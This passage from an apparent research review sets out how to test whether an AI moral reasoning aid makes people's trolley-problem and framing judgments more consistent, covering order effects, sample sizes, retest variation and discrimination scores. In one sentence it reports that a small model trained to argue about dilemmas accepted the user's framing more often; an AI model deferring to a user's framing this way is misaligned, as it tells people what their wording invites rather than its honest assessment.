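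McDonald and colleagues reply to critics that equivalent frames still reveal unreliability. This is true, but it doesn't help anyone decide which frames are equivalent. Their meta-analysis required both versions of a scenario to have the same expected value, which is necessary for equivalence but not sufficient. Programs A and D both have an expected value of 200 survivors, but they are clearly different programs.

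A better safeguard is to state every outcome in the story and vary only the question. In the shark case that Horvath and Wiegmann used, everyone read about both the five swimmers and the fisherman, and only the last words of the claim they rated differed. Demaree-Cotton makes the same point about an older trolley experiment, in which people were more likely to approve of Switch when the question mentioned saving the five than when it mentioned killing the one, though they all knew that five would live and one would die. The wording of such a question can only change which outcome the reader thinks about most, which is hard to defend as a reason for a different verdict. But pairs built this way may produce smaller framing effects for an aid to reduce, as the weak effect of the shark wording on philosophers suggests.

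### Whether an earlier case is evidence about a later one

Someone who judges Push and then Switch may have learned something from Push. In *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, Horne and Livengood (2017) separate two results that researchers usually group together. They call the result an "updating effect" when people answer after each case, so the second answer may reflect what they learned from the first. They call it a "genuine ordering effect" when people answer only after seeing all the cases and the order still makes a difference.

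Most of the philosophical experiments collected answers after each case. Horne and Livengood argue that an updating effect alone is no reason to distrust a judgment, because a person's verdict ought to change when she learns something. Critics of intuition have much less evidence if they mean only genuine ordering effects.

Some evidence suggests that a dilemma can teach people something. Horne and Livengood describe an experiment in which people rated their agreement with various general beliefs, judged a series of moral dilemmas, and then rated the beliefs again. In one dilemma, Transplant, a surgeon could kill a healthy person and use the organs to save several patients. Horne, Powell and Hummel reported in 2015 that a single counterexample can change a moral belief in a stable way.

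Learning can explain why a second answer differs from a first, but people who have seen the same two cases in opposite orders should still end up with the same views. Suppose a person starts with odds of 1 to 2 that diverting the boxcar is wrong. Thinking about Push triples those odds, and thinking about Switch halves them. She ends with odds of 3 to 4 whichever case she considers first, because the order of multiplication makes no difference. Sarnoff (2025), in *The Structure of Sequential Updating*, calls this property order independence and notes that research on how people update their beliefs over time has largely focused on it.

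The ratings of Switch and Push don't show whether order still affects judgments once people have seen the same cases. The academics who rated Switch more leniently had seen only that case, while those who rated it more harshly had already seen Push or Drop. Perhaps the first group would have rated Switch just as harshly after seeing one of the other cases. The equivalence ratings have the same problem, since they compare an answer given before people could have learned anything from the other case with an answer given after.

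A fair test needs a question that everyone answers at the end, and such tests have given mixed results. In a 2012 test, philosophers who had seen the same cases in different orders disagreed afterwards about the doctrine of double effect. According to Schwitzgebel (2015), Horne and Livengood accept that this was a genuine ordering effect. The difference did not appear in a 2015 test.

There is also evidence of order effects within single stories. Leloup, Meert and Samson (2018), in *Moral Judgments Depend on Information Presentation*, analysed the answers of 37 students who read 64 short stories, such as one in which Steve puts a heavy box on a shelf above Nathan. Some versions described whether Steve expected the shelf to break before describing what happened, and others reversed the order. The students read the whole story before deciding how many punishment tokens, from 0 to 6, to give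 Steve. When he meant harm, they gave an average of 3.86 tokens if they learned of his intention last and 3.74 if they learned of it first. When nobody got hurt, they gave 1.69 if they learned of the outcome last and 1.86 if they learned of it first.

The students had the same facts and reached different verdicts, so learning about the case cannot explain the difference. But the differences were small, and the students had only four seconds to answer. People sometimes fail to converge, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that a second answer differs from a first.

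In another experiment, Leloup and colleagues varied whether people first rated how wrong an action was or how much punishment it deserved. The order changed the punishment ratings but not the wrongness ratings. A question adds no facts to a story, but it may make people reflect on their own beliefs, so this order effect may not be plain inconsistency. De Barros (2021) offers a Bayesian model in which each question works as a small experiment that prompts such reflection, and order effects appear in this model. For example, someone who has just asked herself whether Steve did wrong may have thought of something she would otherwise have missed.

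Order can also matter to a reasoner who is unsure what a case has shown her. Horne and Livengood give the standard rule for uncertain evidence, known as Jeffrey conditionalization:

Cr_new(p) = Cr_old(p | e) × Cr_new(e) + Cr_old(p | not-e) × Cr_new(not-e)

Suppose someone is 90% confident that diverting the boxcar is wrong on the assumption that killing one person to save others is almost always wrong, and 10% confident on the assumption that it is not. Suppose also that thinking about Push makes her 80% confident that such killing is almost always wrong, while thinking about Switch makes her 40% confident. She then ends up 74% confident that diverting is wrong if Push comes last, and 42% confident if Switch does.

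This is a real exception to order independence, but a poor defence of the people in these experiments. It arises because the last case replaces what she learned from the earlier one. If each case instead shifted her current confidence by a fixed factor, as in the earlier example, she would converge.

The strongest evidence against the learning explanation comes from philosophers. Most of them already knew Push and Switch, yet the order affected them as much as it did anyone else. Schwitzgebel thinks it unlikely that a significant number of them learned anything in a brief questionnaire that would justify changing their verdicts.

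A familiar case can still remind someone of a consideration she had forgotten. But if Push reminds a philosopher of a good reason to condemn Switch, she was overlooking that reason when she judged Switch alone. If the reminder misleads her, her later verdict is the mistaken one. Either way, her verdict depends on what she happens to have in mind, which is the instability Schwitzgebel objects to.

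A moral reasoning aid could reduce the order effect in either situation. It could offer everyone the lesson of Push, making verdicts on Switch harsher, or help people set Push aside, making those verdicts more lenient. Both changes would make the two groups' ratings more similar, so the test could not show which was an improvement.

### Different cases and different orders

The gap between people's ratings of Switch and Push need not be an error, though it is easy to confuse with an order effect on Switch. Besides the difference that the doctrine of double effect relies on, Wiegmann and colleagues list three others that earlier research had found to influence people: physical contact, the use of personal force, and where in the chain of events the agent intervenes. Someone who thinks any of these matters can consistently rate Push worse, and someone who thinks only the number of deaths matters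 can consistently rate the two cases the same.

Suppose three people rate Switch and Push on Schwitzgebel and Cushman's seven-point scale. The first rates Switch 3 and Push 6 in either order, and the second rates both cases 3 in either order. The third, Carla, rates Switch 3 and Push 6 if she sees Switch first, but rates both 6 if she sees Push first. If all three see Push first, Carla and the second person give equivalence ratings. If all three see Switch first, only the second person does. The change in the rate of equivalence ratings comes entirely from Carla, the only one whose ratings depend on the order.

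Order also affects moral judgments in cases more ordinary than trolley problems. In an experiment by Haidt and Baron that Demaree-Cotton describes, Nick lies to Kathy about a defect in the car he is selling her. Participants judged three versions, in which the two are strangers, acquaintances or friends. When the strangers came first, 88% rated the lie as worse between friends than between strangers, compared with 66% when the friends came first. Reasonable people can disagree about whether it's worse to cheat a friend, but the order of the stories shouldn't affect their answer. Participants rated each version as they went along, though, so learning could explain part of this gap too.

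### Which changes are safest

Some changes are much easier to call irrelevant than others. This table ranks six of them from safest to least safe.

| What changes | Can a test treat it as irrelevant? | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Answer labels and names | Yes, almost always | A name can suggest a person's sex, background or relationship to someone |
| Order of the options | Yes, almost always | The first option may look like the default |
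| Order of the cases | Usually | The first case may teach people something about the next |
| Equivalent wording | Usually, if the text states every outcome | Wording can imply "at least", or hint at a recommendation |
| Point of view | Doubtful | People know more about themselves than about a stranger |
| Physical contact | No | Many people think it matters morally |

Even changing names takes some care. Leloup and colleagues gave the two characters in each story names that were equally common in Belgium, made them the same gender, and did not say how they were related, so that readers would not assume that they were friends or family. Changing the order in which a story gives its facts is also safe, as long as the events stay in the same order, since a smile followed by a frown means something different from the reverse.

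McDonald and colleagues also discuss influences unrelated to the case, such as a bad smell in the room. These are probably the safest to treat as morally irrelevant, but an earlier meta-analysis found that their effects are weaker than many psychologists had claimed, so an aid would have little to reduce.

Point of view is more controversial. Sinnott-Armstrong treats the identity of the person acting as irrelevant. Demaree-Cotton is highly sceptical of this, because people know much more about their own motives, abilities and likely feelings afterwards than about those of a fictional character. In the study by Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich, 53% of laypeople thought that a character called Jim was morally obliged to shoot one captive to save the others, but only 19% thought so when the story was about "you". Someone who doubts that she could shoot the captive might have a reason for answering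 differently. A later study by Horvath and Wiegmann did not find this kind of effect.

A test clearly can't treat a change in physical contact as morally irrelevant. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's participants rated Push worse than Drop (5.3 against 4.5 on average), although the two cases differ in physical contact and not in any way that matters under the doctrine of double effect. Asked directly, about 60% of the philosophers said that harming someone in a personal, face-to-face way is morally the same as harming them impersonally, over a quarter said it is better, and a little more than a tenth said it is worse. Counting different ratings of Push and Drop as an error would mean assuming that one side of this disagreement is right.

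### Who decides what is irrelevant

Schwitzgebel and Cushman chose cases by looking for influences that they assumed philosophers "would not endorse as legitimate upon reflection". *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a review of this literature, uses a similar standard and counts judgments as unreliable when they depend on factors that seem irrelevant on reflection. By this standard, a factor is irrelevant if the person would reject its influence after thinking about it.

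The rule avoids an answer key for individual cases but still depends on moral judgments. One is that a victim's name doesn't affect whether it is permissible to kill him, which is much less controversial than any verdict on Push. Someone who thinks only consequences matter and a defender of the doctrine of double effect disagree about Push but agree that the name is irrelevant. McDonald and colleagues, writing about the dispute over moral intuitions, rely on factors that both sides agree are irrelevant. Using only factors that rival moral theories treat as irrelevant also keeps the designer's opinions out of the test.

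A stricter test would ask participants whether the change is morally relevant instead of assuming their answer. Troop and Lagnado came close by asking about principles. Most participants preferred to decide each legal case on its own merits, so they would probably reject the influence of an earlier one. But that principle is too broad to settle whether a person may learn from an earlier case.

Asking people what is irrelevant has its own problem, because their reflective answers can shift too. In a 2015 study, philosophers' opinions about personal harm depended partly on whether they had just judged Push or Drop. If a researcher showed people these cases and then asked whether contact matters, their answers would depend partly on which case they had seen. An aid could make this worse by persuading a user that contact matters. She would then endorse a difference between her judgments that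 she used to consider a mistake, and it would no longer count against her. Researchers would therefore need to ask what people consider irrelevant before showing them any cases or giving them the aid.

The rule also doesn't count a prejudice as an error if the person who holds it accepts it. Suppose a man thinks on reflection that a victim's ethnicity should affect whether it is permissible to kill him. By his own standard, he makes no error when he changes his verdict because the victim's name suggests a different ethnicity. We could call it an error by relying on the judgment of most people or of rival moral theories instead of the man's, but we would then have to defend the moral claim that ethnicity doesn't matter. That is easy to defend, but a similar claim about physical contact would be much harder because philosophers disagree about whether it matters.

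## How the test is set up and scored

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a moral reasoning aid reduces the order effect in Switch and Push. A computer randomly decides whether each participant gets the aid and which case they judge first. This produces four groups, or cells, one for each combination of aid or no aid and case order. A framing trial has the same structure, with two wordings in place of the two orders.

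### One trial from start to finish

Every participant reads one case, rates the act from 1 (best) to 7 (worst), and then does the same for the other case. Participants with the aid consult it between reading each case and rating the act. The researcher has to decide beforehand whether the aid keeps the first conversation when the second begins. Only an aid that keeps it can remind a user that she has just condemned a similar act, so we can learn little about one version from a trial of the other.

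Consulting an AI takes time, and extra time might change people's answers by itself. In the 2015 study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman, people told to reflect spent a median of 98 seconds on the first trolley case, compared with 49 seconds for everyone else. One remedy is to add a group that waits for a similar time or chats with the same AI about something unrelated.

The scoring can follow Schwitzgebel and Cushman, who counted equivalence ratings. They excluded the 2% of people who rated Switch worse than the other case and the few answers given in under four seconds. Doing so is riskier in a trial of an aid, because the aid could change how many people give the unusual answer or how quickly they respond, and the exclusions would then remove different kinds of people from different cells. It is safer to keep everyone and count the unusual answers as non-equivalent.

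Two subtractions then give the result:

- Order effect = equivalence ratings when Push comes first − equivalence ratings when Switch comes first
- Aid's effect = order effect without the aid − order effect with the aid

In this example the unaided figures are the ones Schwitzgebel and Cushman observed, and the aided figures are invented.

| | Switch first | Push first | Order effect |
|---|---|---|---|
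| Without the aid (observed in 2015) | 24% | 45% | 21 points |
| With the aid (invented) | 30% | 40% | 10 points |

The aid has removed 11 of the order effect's 21 points, but has barely changed how often people treat the two cases alike, which averages about 35% in both rows. The overall rate can also change without the order effect shrinking. In 2015, people who were told to reflect gave equivalence ratings less often (39% against 54%), but Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no sign that their order effect was smaller.

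The second subtraction gives too high a score to an aid that overcorrects. If aided people gave equivalence ratings 40% of the time with Switch first and 30% with Push first, their order effect would be −10 points and the aid's effect would be 31 points, compared with 21 for an aid that removed the order effect entirely. A trial should therefore report the aided order effect alongside the difference, and count a reversal as a remaining order effect.

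### How many people it takes

Chance alone will make the four cells differ, so the trial needs enough people for a real reduction to stand out. Researchers usually aim for an 80% chance of detecting the effect they expect (80% power), using a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no effect in either direction. For percentages, the number of people needed in each cell is approximately

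n = 7.85 × V / D²

Here D is the difference to detect, as a proportion. V is the sum of p(1 − p) over all cells in the comparison, where p is the proportion of equivalence ratings in each cell. It reflects how much chance variation the cells contribute. The constant 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.842)², where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% target and 0.842 to the 80% target.

For the unaided order effect, D is 0.21 and V is 0.24 × 0.76 + 0.45 × 0.55, or 0.43, so detecting it requires about 77 people per cell. For the aid's effect, D is 0.11 and V rises to 0.88 because it also includes the aided cells, so detecting it requires about 570 people per cell, or about 2,280 in all.

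The increase has two sources. The reduction is about half as large as the order effect itself, which multiplies the number of people needed per cell by 3.6. Estimating it also combines the chance variation of four cells instead of two, which doubles that number. A trial with 77 people per cell would reliably find an order effect among the unaided, which might reassure the researcher that her materials work, but it would detect the 11-point reduction only about 18% of the time. Even with 2,280 people in total, a measured reduction of 11 points would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 19 points.

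In the 2015 test of reflection, about 1,360 people gave usable pairs of trolley ratings, or roughly 340 per cell. By the same arithmetic, Schwitzgebel and Cushman had only slightly better than an even chance of detecting an 11-point reduction in the order effect. Their null result is therefore good evidence that reflection didn't remove most of the effect, but much weaker evidence that it didn't halve it.

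A trial would need fewer participants if it analysed the ratings themselves. The average rating of Switch shifted by 0.62 standard deviations in 2015, and a trial could detect a halving of that shift with about 1,300 people. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also analysed equivalence ratings because these depend less on how people use the numbers on a scale and correspond more closely to the doctrine of double effect, under which the two cases differ by an unspecified amount. An aid trial could use the Switch ratings as its main measure and report the equivalence ratings too.

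The outlook is worse for framing effects. Before correcting for publication bias, McDonald and colleagues found an average moral framing effect equivalent to a gap of about 22 points between two wordings in an evenly split choice. Detecting an aid that halves this gap would take about 2,500 people. After the correction, the gap is about 10 points, and detecting a halving would take about 12,500. A researcher who relies on the uncorrected average could easily run a trial a fifth of the necessary size. Cases with unusually large effects, such as the disease problem, would allow smaller trials, but the results might not apply to ordinary moral questions.

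### Group averages and individual scores

In the four-cell design, each person sees one order or one wording. This between-subjects design gives only group averages, in which opposite shifts cancel out. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) argue that such designs alone cannot accurately estimate the extent of moral framing effects. They had the same people judge both versions for four types of framing effect, and concluded that the results strengthened the case against the reliability of some moral judgments.

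A within-subjects design of this kind gives each person a score. For each pair of equivalent cases, the researcher takes the difference between the person's two ratings, ignores the sign, and adds up the results:

S = |a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₖ − bₖ|

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the ratings of the two versions of pair i, and k is the number of pairs. *Fallible but improvable*, a 2026 conference abstract, reports an online experiment that used this score with 1,313 people. Participants rated five pairs of morally equivalent cases on a six-point scale, so the score could run from 0 to 25. The average first-attempt score was 5.16, and people gave different ratings to the two versions in 62% of pairs.

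Each person gives both ratings, so a trial needs only two groups, one with the aid and one without. Two of the experiment's conditions differed by 0.27 standard deviations, and about 215 people per group would be enough to detect a difference of that size.

But someone who recognises the second version may repeat her earlier answer because she remembers it or wants to look consistent. In the 2015 study, the framing gap had nearly disappeared by the second problem. When that happens, the unaided group has little inconsistency left for an aid to reduce. Putting unrelated cases between the two versions helps, as does waiting several days, though people's answers also drift over that time for reasons unrelated to wording.

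Order effects are harder to score within subjects than wording effects, because a person can judge Switch for the first time only once. To measure one person's order effect, a researcher would have to bring her back and reverse the order, but by then she has already seen Push.

A test that gives people a second attempt also needs a control group that answers twice without the aid. When people in the same experiment judged all the pairs again, the average inconsistency score fell by 23% among those who simply answered again with the cases on separate screens, and by 38% among those who saw the paired cases together on one screen. An aid that people consult before a second attempt would therefore appear to reduce inconsistency by about 23% even if it did nothing.

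The 23% reduction is the average of each person's own percentage reduction, whereas the group's average score fell by 28%, from 5.11 to 3.68. Averaging individual percentages gives a lot of weight to people who were nearly consistent at the start, since going from 1 to 2 counts as a 100% increase. Someone who starts at 0 has no defined percentage reduction, which may be why the analysis of two groups covered only 861 of their 878 people. Comparing the scores themselves, after adjusting for where each person started, avoids both problems.

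Showing people cases together rather than apart can reverse which act they judge worse, as well as change how inconsistent their judgments are. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy and colleagues describe studies that compared killing one person directly to save many with killing one person indirectly to save a few. People rated the direct killing as worse when they judged one act at a time (separate evaluation), but as better when they judged both together (joint evaluation). An aid that shows the user her previous case next to the current one turns separate evaluation into joint evaluation, and her verdicts may change for that reason alone. The comparison group should therefore also see the cases side by side, without the aid.

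Trials should also score order and wording separately. The small model that De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained to argue about dilemmas became less sensitive to the order of the options but accepted the user's framing more often (7.5% of the time, up from 5.2%). If people can change in the same way, a combined score would average an improvement on one with a decline on the other.

### When fewer flips don't mean less influence

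A flip is a change of verdict between two equivalent versions. Whether someone flips depends on how strongly the wording pushes her, but also on how close she was to changing her mind anyway. A strong push won't change the verdict of someone with a firm opinion, while a weak one may change the verdict of someone who is undecided. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separates the two with a simple formula, designed for language models but usable for people:

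P = σ((θ ± m)/s), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

P is the probability of approving an act. The leaning, θ, is how far the person favours the act without the influence of either wording, and a leaning of zero means she is undecided. Susceptibility, m, is the effect of the frame, which is added under one wording and subtracted under the other. The spread, s, is how gradually approval rises as the leaning grows. If s is small, even a slight leaning produces nearly the same verdict every time, and if it is large, her answers vary even when she leans clearly one way.

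Take a push of 1 and a spread of 1. Someone with a leaning of 0.5 approves 82% of the time under the favourable wording and 38% under the unfavourable one, a gap of 44 points. Someone with a leaning of 3 approves 98% and 88% of the time, a gap of 10. The wording pushes both equally hard. (Huang's leanings run only from −1 to 1, but dividing all three numbers by four brings these examples into that range without changing any percentage.)

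An aid could therefore narrow the gap in several ways, and only one of them reduces the push. These examples all start from a person with a leaning of 0.5:

| What the aid changes | Approval under the two wordings | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82% and 38% | 44 points |
| It halves the push (m = 0.5) | 73% and 50% | 23 points |
| It makes the person more decided (θ = 3) | 98% and 88% | 10 points |
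| It makes answers more random (s = 3) | 62% and 46% | 16 points |

The aid that makes her less susceptible narrows the gap least. The one that makes her answers more random narrows it more, even though it makes her verdicts worse by almost any standard. A helpful aid could even look harmful. Suppose it shows someone with a firm opinion the other side of the argument, which lowers her leaning from 3 to 0.5, and also halves the push. Her gap would grow from 10 points to 23.

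The same problem affects equivalence ratings. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The odds of an equivalence rating rise by a factor of about 2.6 when its probability goes from 24% to 45%, a gap of 21 points, and also when it goes from 80% to 91%, a gap of 11. So an aid that persuaded most people to treat Switch and Push alike could seem to remove about half the order effect without making anyone less susceptible to order. Reporting the change in odds alongside the change in points would show this.

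The formula also gives reason for caution about Lanteri and colleagues' result for Push, which 46% of people accepted in one order and 48% in the other. If everyone were undecided, such a small difference would mean that order hardly influences judgments of Push, because an influence should show most clearly near 50%. But the percentages would also be this close if nearly half the group firmly accepted the act and the rest firmly rejected it. Each person would then be far from changing her mind, and even a strong influence would barely change the percentages.

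To use the formula, a researcher needs to measure leanings separately from the verdicts that the wording might distort. Huang asked language models to rate both courses of action in each dilemma on graded scales, in 24 forms, and took the difference in average acceptability as the leaning. For people, a researcher could collect ratings from 0 to 100 in an earlier session or from a separate group. An earlier session may make people commit to an opinion, and a separate group gives the leaning of a typical participant instead of each person's own. Huang could also repeat every question many times, because each request to a model started with no memory of the others. People would remember their earlier answers, so a researcher would have to fit the formula to many people and several cases at once, with separate values of m and s for the aided and unaided groups.

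The formula assumes that the two wordings push equally hard in opposite directions, which may be wrong for people. Estimates of m and s also depend mainly on cases near the point of indecision, so a trial that uses only cases on which people have firm opinions will reveal little about susceptibility. Huang tested the fitted formula on ten new dilemmas with one model, fixing the predictions before looking at the yes-or-no answers. On a scale from −1 to 1, the predicted average effects were −0.44 for the answer word and −0.37 for the position of the answers on the page, and the observed effects were −0.49 and −0.32. But predictions for single dilemmas were poor, correlating only 0.20 and 0.39 with the results, and for position, assuming that the old average still held would have been more accurate. These results give some support for using the formula to compare groups across a set of cases,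 but none for using it to grade one person on one case.

Huang also warns against treating an estimate of m near zero as proof of robustness when the margin of error is wide. Likewise, failing to find an order effect among aided users doesn't show that none remains, so the researcher should say in advance how small an effect would count as negligible and recruit enough people to rule out anything larger.

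### Retest variation

People change their answers even when the question stays the same. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people six dilemmas in which an agent could sacrifice one person to save five, then gave them the same dilemmas again six to eight days later. Each person saw the dilemmas in the same order both times, so order could not explain any changes. The researchers changed the characters' names to make the stories harder to recognise.

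On average across the dilemmas, 49% of people changed their rating on the seven-point scale, and those who did moved it by nearly two points. In 14% of cases the rating crossed the midpoint, reversing the person's view on whether the agent should act. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.66.

These changes would matter less if people had thought about the dilemmas in the meantime and found reasons to revise their views. To check, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong invited everyone back for a third session. The changes mostly didn't last, and people who had changed a rating between the first two sessions had about three times the odds of changing it again. Only 16% said that thinking or talking about a dilemma had changed their mind, and they accounted for about a sixth of the changed ratings. People who were nearly undecided would behave like this, because small influences on the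 day could move them either way.

Retest variation affects the individual score most, because the score ignores the direction of each difference, so random changes can only add to it. If 49% of ratings change by an average of 1.93 points, then asking the same question twice produces an average difference of about 0.95 points. Over five pairs that comes to 4.7, without any change in wording or order. The average score in the 2026 experiment was 5.16. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the studies used different scales and cases, and only one left a week between ratings. Still, they show that a researcher can't attribute the whole score to wording or order.

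The solution is to repeat some questions unchanged in both the aided and unaided groups. In this example, the 14% comes from the stability study and all the other figures are invented.

| | Verdict flips after rewording | Verdict flips on the identical question | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 24% | 14% | 10 points |
| Aid A | 16% | 14% | 2 points |
| Aid B | 16% | 6% | 10 points |

Both aids reduce flips by the same amount, but Aid A does it by making people less sensitive to wording, while Aid B makes their answers steadier in general without changing the influence of the wording. Steadier answers may be useful, but a trial that only reworded cases would give both aids the same score. The subtraction is approximate, because a random change can cancel the effect of a rewording as well as add to it.

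In a between-subjects design, retest variation doesn't create a gap between orders, because it affects both orders about equally. But it can hide one, as the row for more random answers in the earlier table illustrates. An aid that confuses people could hide an order effect this way, so a between-subjects trial should also include some repeated questions.

### Discrimination

Someone who gives every case the same rating will show no order effect, framing effect or retest variation. The score should therefore depend not only on consistency but also on discrimination, which means responding differently to cases that differ in a morally relevant way.

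Psychologists who study expertise have faced the same problem in fields where no one can check an expert's judgments against the truth. Weiss and Shanteau (2003), in *Empirical assessment of expertise*, proposed judging experts by two things they should do in any field: tell different cases apart, and treat similar cases alike. They combined them in the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau (CWS) ratio:

CWS = discrimination / inconsistency

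The two parts of the ratio can be measured in different ways. One common choice is to measure discrimination by the variance between a person's average ratings of different cases, and inconsistency by the variance among her ratings of equivalent versions of the same case, averaged across cases.

Suppose someone rates three cases, each in two wordings, on the seven-point scale. Without an aid, she gives 2 and 3 to the first case, 4 and 5 to the second, and 6 and 7 to the third. Her three averages have a variance of 4, and the variance within each pair is 0.5, so her ratio is 8. With the aid, she gives 4 and 4, 4 and 4, and 4 and 5. Her sum of absolute differences improves from 3 to 1, but her ratio worsens from 8 to 0.5 because she now rates the three cases almost the same.

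The ratio becomes extremely large when someone is almost perfectly consistent, and it is undefined for someone who answers 4 every time, because that means dividing zero by zero. Reporting the two parts separately avoids these problems and shows which part the aid has changed.

A more serious problem is that any consistent difference between cases improves the ratio, even a foolish one. Someone who always rated acts by men as worse than the same acts by women would score well. A trial of a moral reasoning aid therefore needs pairs of cases in which the difference clearly matters morally. Switch and Push won't do, because people can reasonably rate them the same. A better pair would be pushing a man to save five people and pushing him when it saves nobody, since the second is worse under almost any moral theory. Such pairs rely on a moral assumption, as does treating a victim's name as irrelevant,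 but hardly anyone would dispute it.

Evidence that the ratio identifies good judges is mixed. Weiss and Shanteau reported two studies in which it separated experts from non-experts. Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins, in *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, asked qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students to rate the risk of flying in various weather scenarios. The three groups' ratios didn't differ significantly, and flying experience was unrelated to the ratio. Perhaps geography students know a lot about weather, or perhaps the ratio misses much of what pilots learn. Either way, we should expect a good judge to have a high ratio, but a high ratio doesn't prove that someone is a good judge. In a trial of an aid, the ratio is mainly useful for catching people who have become consistent because they no longer distinguish between cases.

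### When to test carry-over

Carry-over is an effect of the aid that remains when the person later judges without it. Whether a lack of carry-over is a defect depends on what the aid is for. It may not matter to a hospital ethics committee that always has the aid available, but it will matter to a teacher who wants students to reason better.

Researchers should wait until the aided judgments are complete to test whether people have learned from the aid, so that the extra questions can't affect the main result. Everyone, including the unaided group, then judges new cases without the aid. A test on the same day shows whether people can apply what they have just done to another case. A second test about a week later shows whether any of the learning lasts. The cases should be new because someone who remembers her earlier verdict can repeat it without having learned anything. To find out whether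 people still hold the verdicts they reached with the aid, the researcher can also repeat some of the old cases with new names, as Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong did.

Having separate groups judge cases with and without the aid takes more participants than having each person do both, but it avoids two errors. People who start with the aid may carry its influence into the unaided cases, which would make the aid look less useful than it is. If they start without it, the aid would get credit for the effect of practice, because people's consistency improves when they simply answer again.

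They also require recruiting more people, especially with a delay. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong recruited 461 people but had 288 usable participants after the second session, because the rest failed an attention check or didn't return. At that rate, a trial that needed 2,280 people at the end would have to recruit about 3,650. If different kinds of people leave the aided and unaided groups, the groups are no longer comparable, and recruiting more won't fix that. The lasting effect is also likely to be smaller than the immediate one. If half of the 11-point reduction lasted the week, detecting it would take about 9,000 people at the final session.

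## What reflection and side-by-side comparison achieve without AI

Before building an AI aid to make people more consistent, a researcher could try telling them to think harder or showing them the two cases side by side. Experimenters have tried both. An aid should have to beat whichever works better, since it achieves little if a simpler method would do the same.

### Telling people to think harder

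In their 2015 study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave the people they asked to reflect a 15-second wait and instructions on how to reflect. Before the first case, they told this group to weigh the arguments for and against whatever answer first attracted them, and to imagine how they would respond to "different ways of describing the case". They repeated the advice after every case and kept the text on the screen during the wait.

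The advice suited the task well, because the next case really was a variant of the one people had just read. Someone reading Switch could have thought of Push before seeing it, and someone reading about the number saved could have worked out the number of deaths. The reflection group also took much longer to answer. These are the median times in seconds:

| | Reflection group | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
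| First trolley case | 98 | 49 |
| Second trolley case | 66 | 34 |
| First framing problem | 77 | 45 |
| Second framing problem | 59 | 33 |

Each gap is longer than the 15-second wait, so people seem to have done more than wait, though they probably spent some of the extra time reading the advice.

The order and framing effects did not measurably shrink, although the study could have missed a halving of the order effect. Among those who reflected, philosophers did no better than other academics.

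Reflection did change people's verdicts. The regression results imply that it made ratings of Drop about 0.4 standard deviations harsher and ratings of Push about 0.2 harsher, but barely changed ratings of Switch. The shift for Drop is larger than the order effect (0.31). So reflection left the academics more opposed to using a person's death as a means, but the order of the cases still influenced them about as much as it did everyone else.

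Perhaps people who look for arguments mostly find arguments about the case in front of them. The instruction mentioned other versions of the case but didn't supply one, and the data don't show how many people thought of one themselves.

Other research on reflection and moral judgment doesn't help much, because most of it measures which verdict people reach after thinking, not whether different wording would change that verdict. According to *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* (Rehren and Blunden, 2024), a systematic review found that most experiments that encouraged or inhibited reflection had no significant effect on moral judgments. *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* lists some experiments in which people under time pressure were less willing to sacrifice one person for the greater good, some in which they were more willing, and some in which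 the pressure made no difference.

The better evidence that careful thought reduces framing effects comes from experiments on gambles. *Deliberation decreases the likelihood of expressing dominant responses* (Martiny-Huenger, Bieleke and colleagues, 2020) reports three experiments with between 53 and 69 students each. Every student made dozens of choices between a small certain payout and a large risky one, with outcomes described sometimes as gains and sometimes as losses. Some students first adopted the plan "If I make a decision, then I will think carefully". Students who deliberated more showed a smaller framing effect. An earlier experiment by Takemura also found that more thinking reduced the framing effect, but one by Igou and Bless found that more thinking increased it.

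Martiny-Huenger and colleagues suspect that deliberation reduces framing effects by delaying the answer, which gives the first one that comes to mind time to fade and another time to replace it. They cite experiments in which three- and four-year-olds made fewer mistakes after a short enforced wait, even when the experimenter distracted them, so the children can't have been using the time to think. If they are right, a smaller framing effect after deliberation isn't evidence of better reasoning. Their explanation might also account for why a 15-second wait didn't help the academics. The people who received no advice already took about 45 seconds over the first framing problem, which may have been long enough for a first reaction to fade.

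### Judging the same pairs twice

The best evidence on comparison comes from *Fallible but improvable*, which the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology's conference programme (ESPP 2026) attributes to Veronika Luptakova, Alex Voorhoeve and Matteo Galizzi. In the main experiment, they randomly divided people into three groups, which differed only in how they saw the five pairs of equivalent cases the second time. One group saw the cases on separate screens again. Another saw each pair together on one screen. The third also saw each pair together, but first the researchers showed them their earlier answers and asked whether they were consistent.

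These are the groups' inconsistency scores, where 0 is fully consistent and 25 is the maximum:

| Second round | Average score, first round | Average score, second round | Average individual reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate screens again | 5.11 | 3.68 | 23% |
| Pairs together | 5.10 | 2.98 | 38% |
| Pairs together, after the consistency question | 5.26 | 2.82 | 48% |

The researchers preregistered two comparisons. Seeing the pairs together reduced inconsistency significantly more than judging them separately again (p < .001). Adding the consistency question made no significant further difference (p = .069).

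The rise from 38% to 48%, which missed the threshold, may overstate the improvement because both figures are averages of individual percentages. The groups' average scores fell by 42% and 46%, a much smaller gap. The third group also started slightly higher, and the two groups finished only 0.16 points apart on a 25-point scale. With about 430 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.19 standard deviations or more, so the question may have a small benefit that the experiment was likely to miss.

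The results look more impressive for the pairs that people had rated inconsistently in the first round. Among people who judged the cases again on separate screens, 56% of these pairs became more consistent and 38% became fully consistent. Among people who saw both cases in a pair together, the figures were 68% and 52%.

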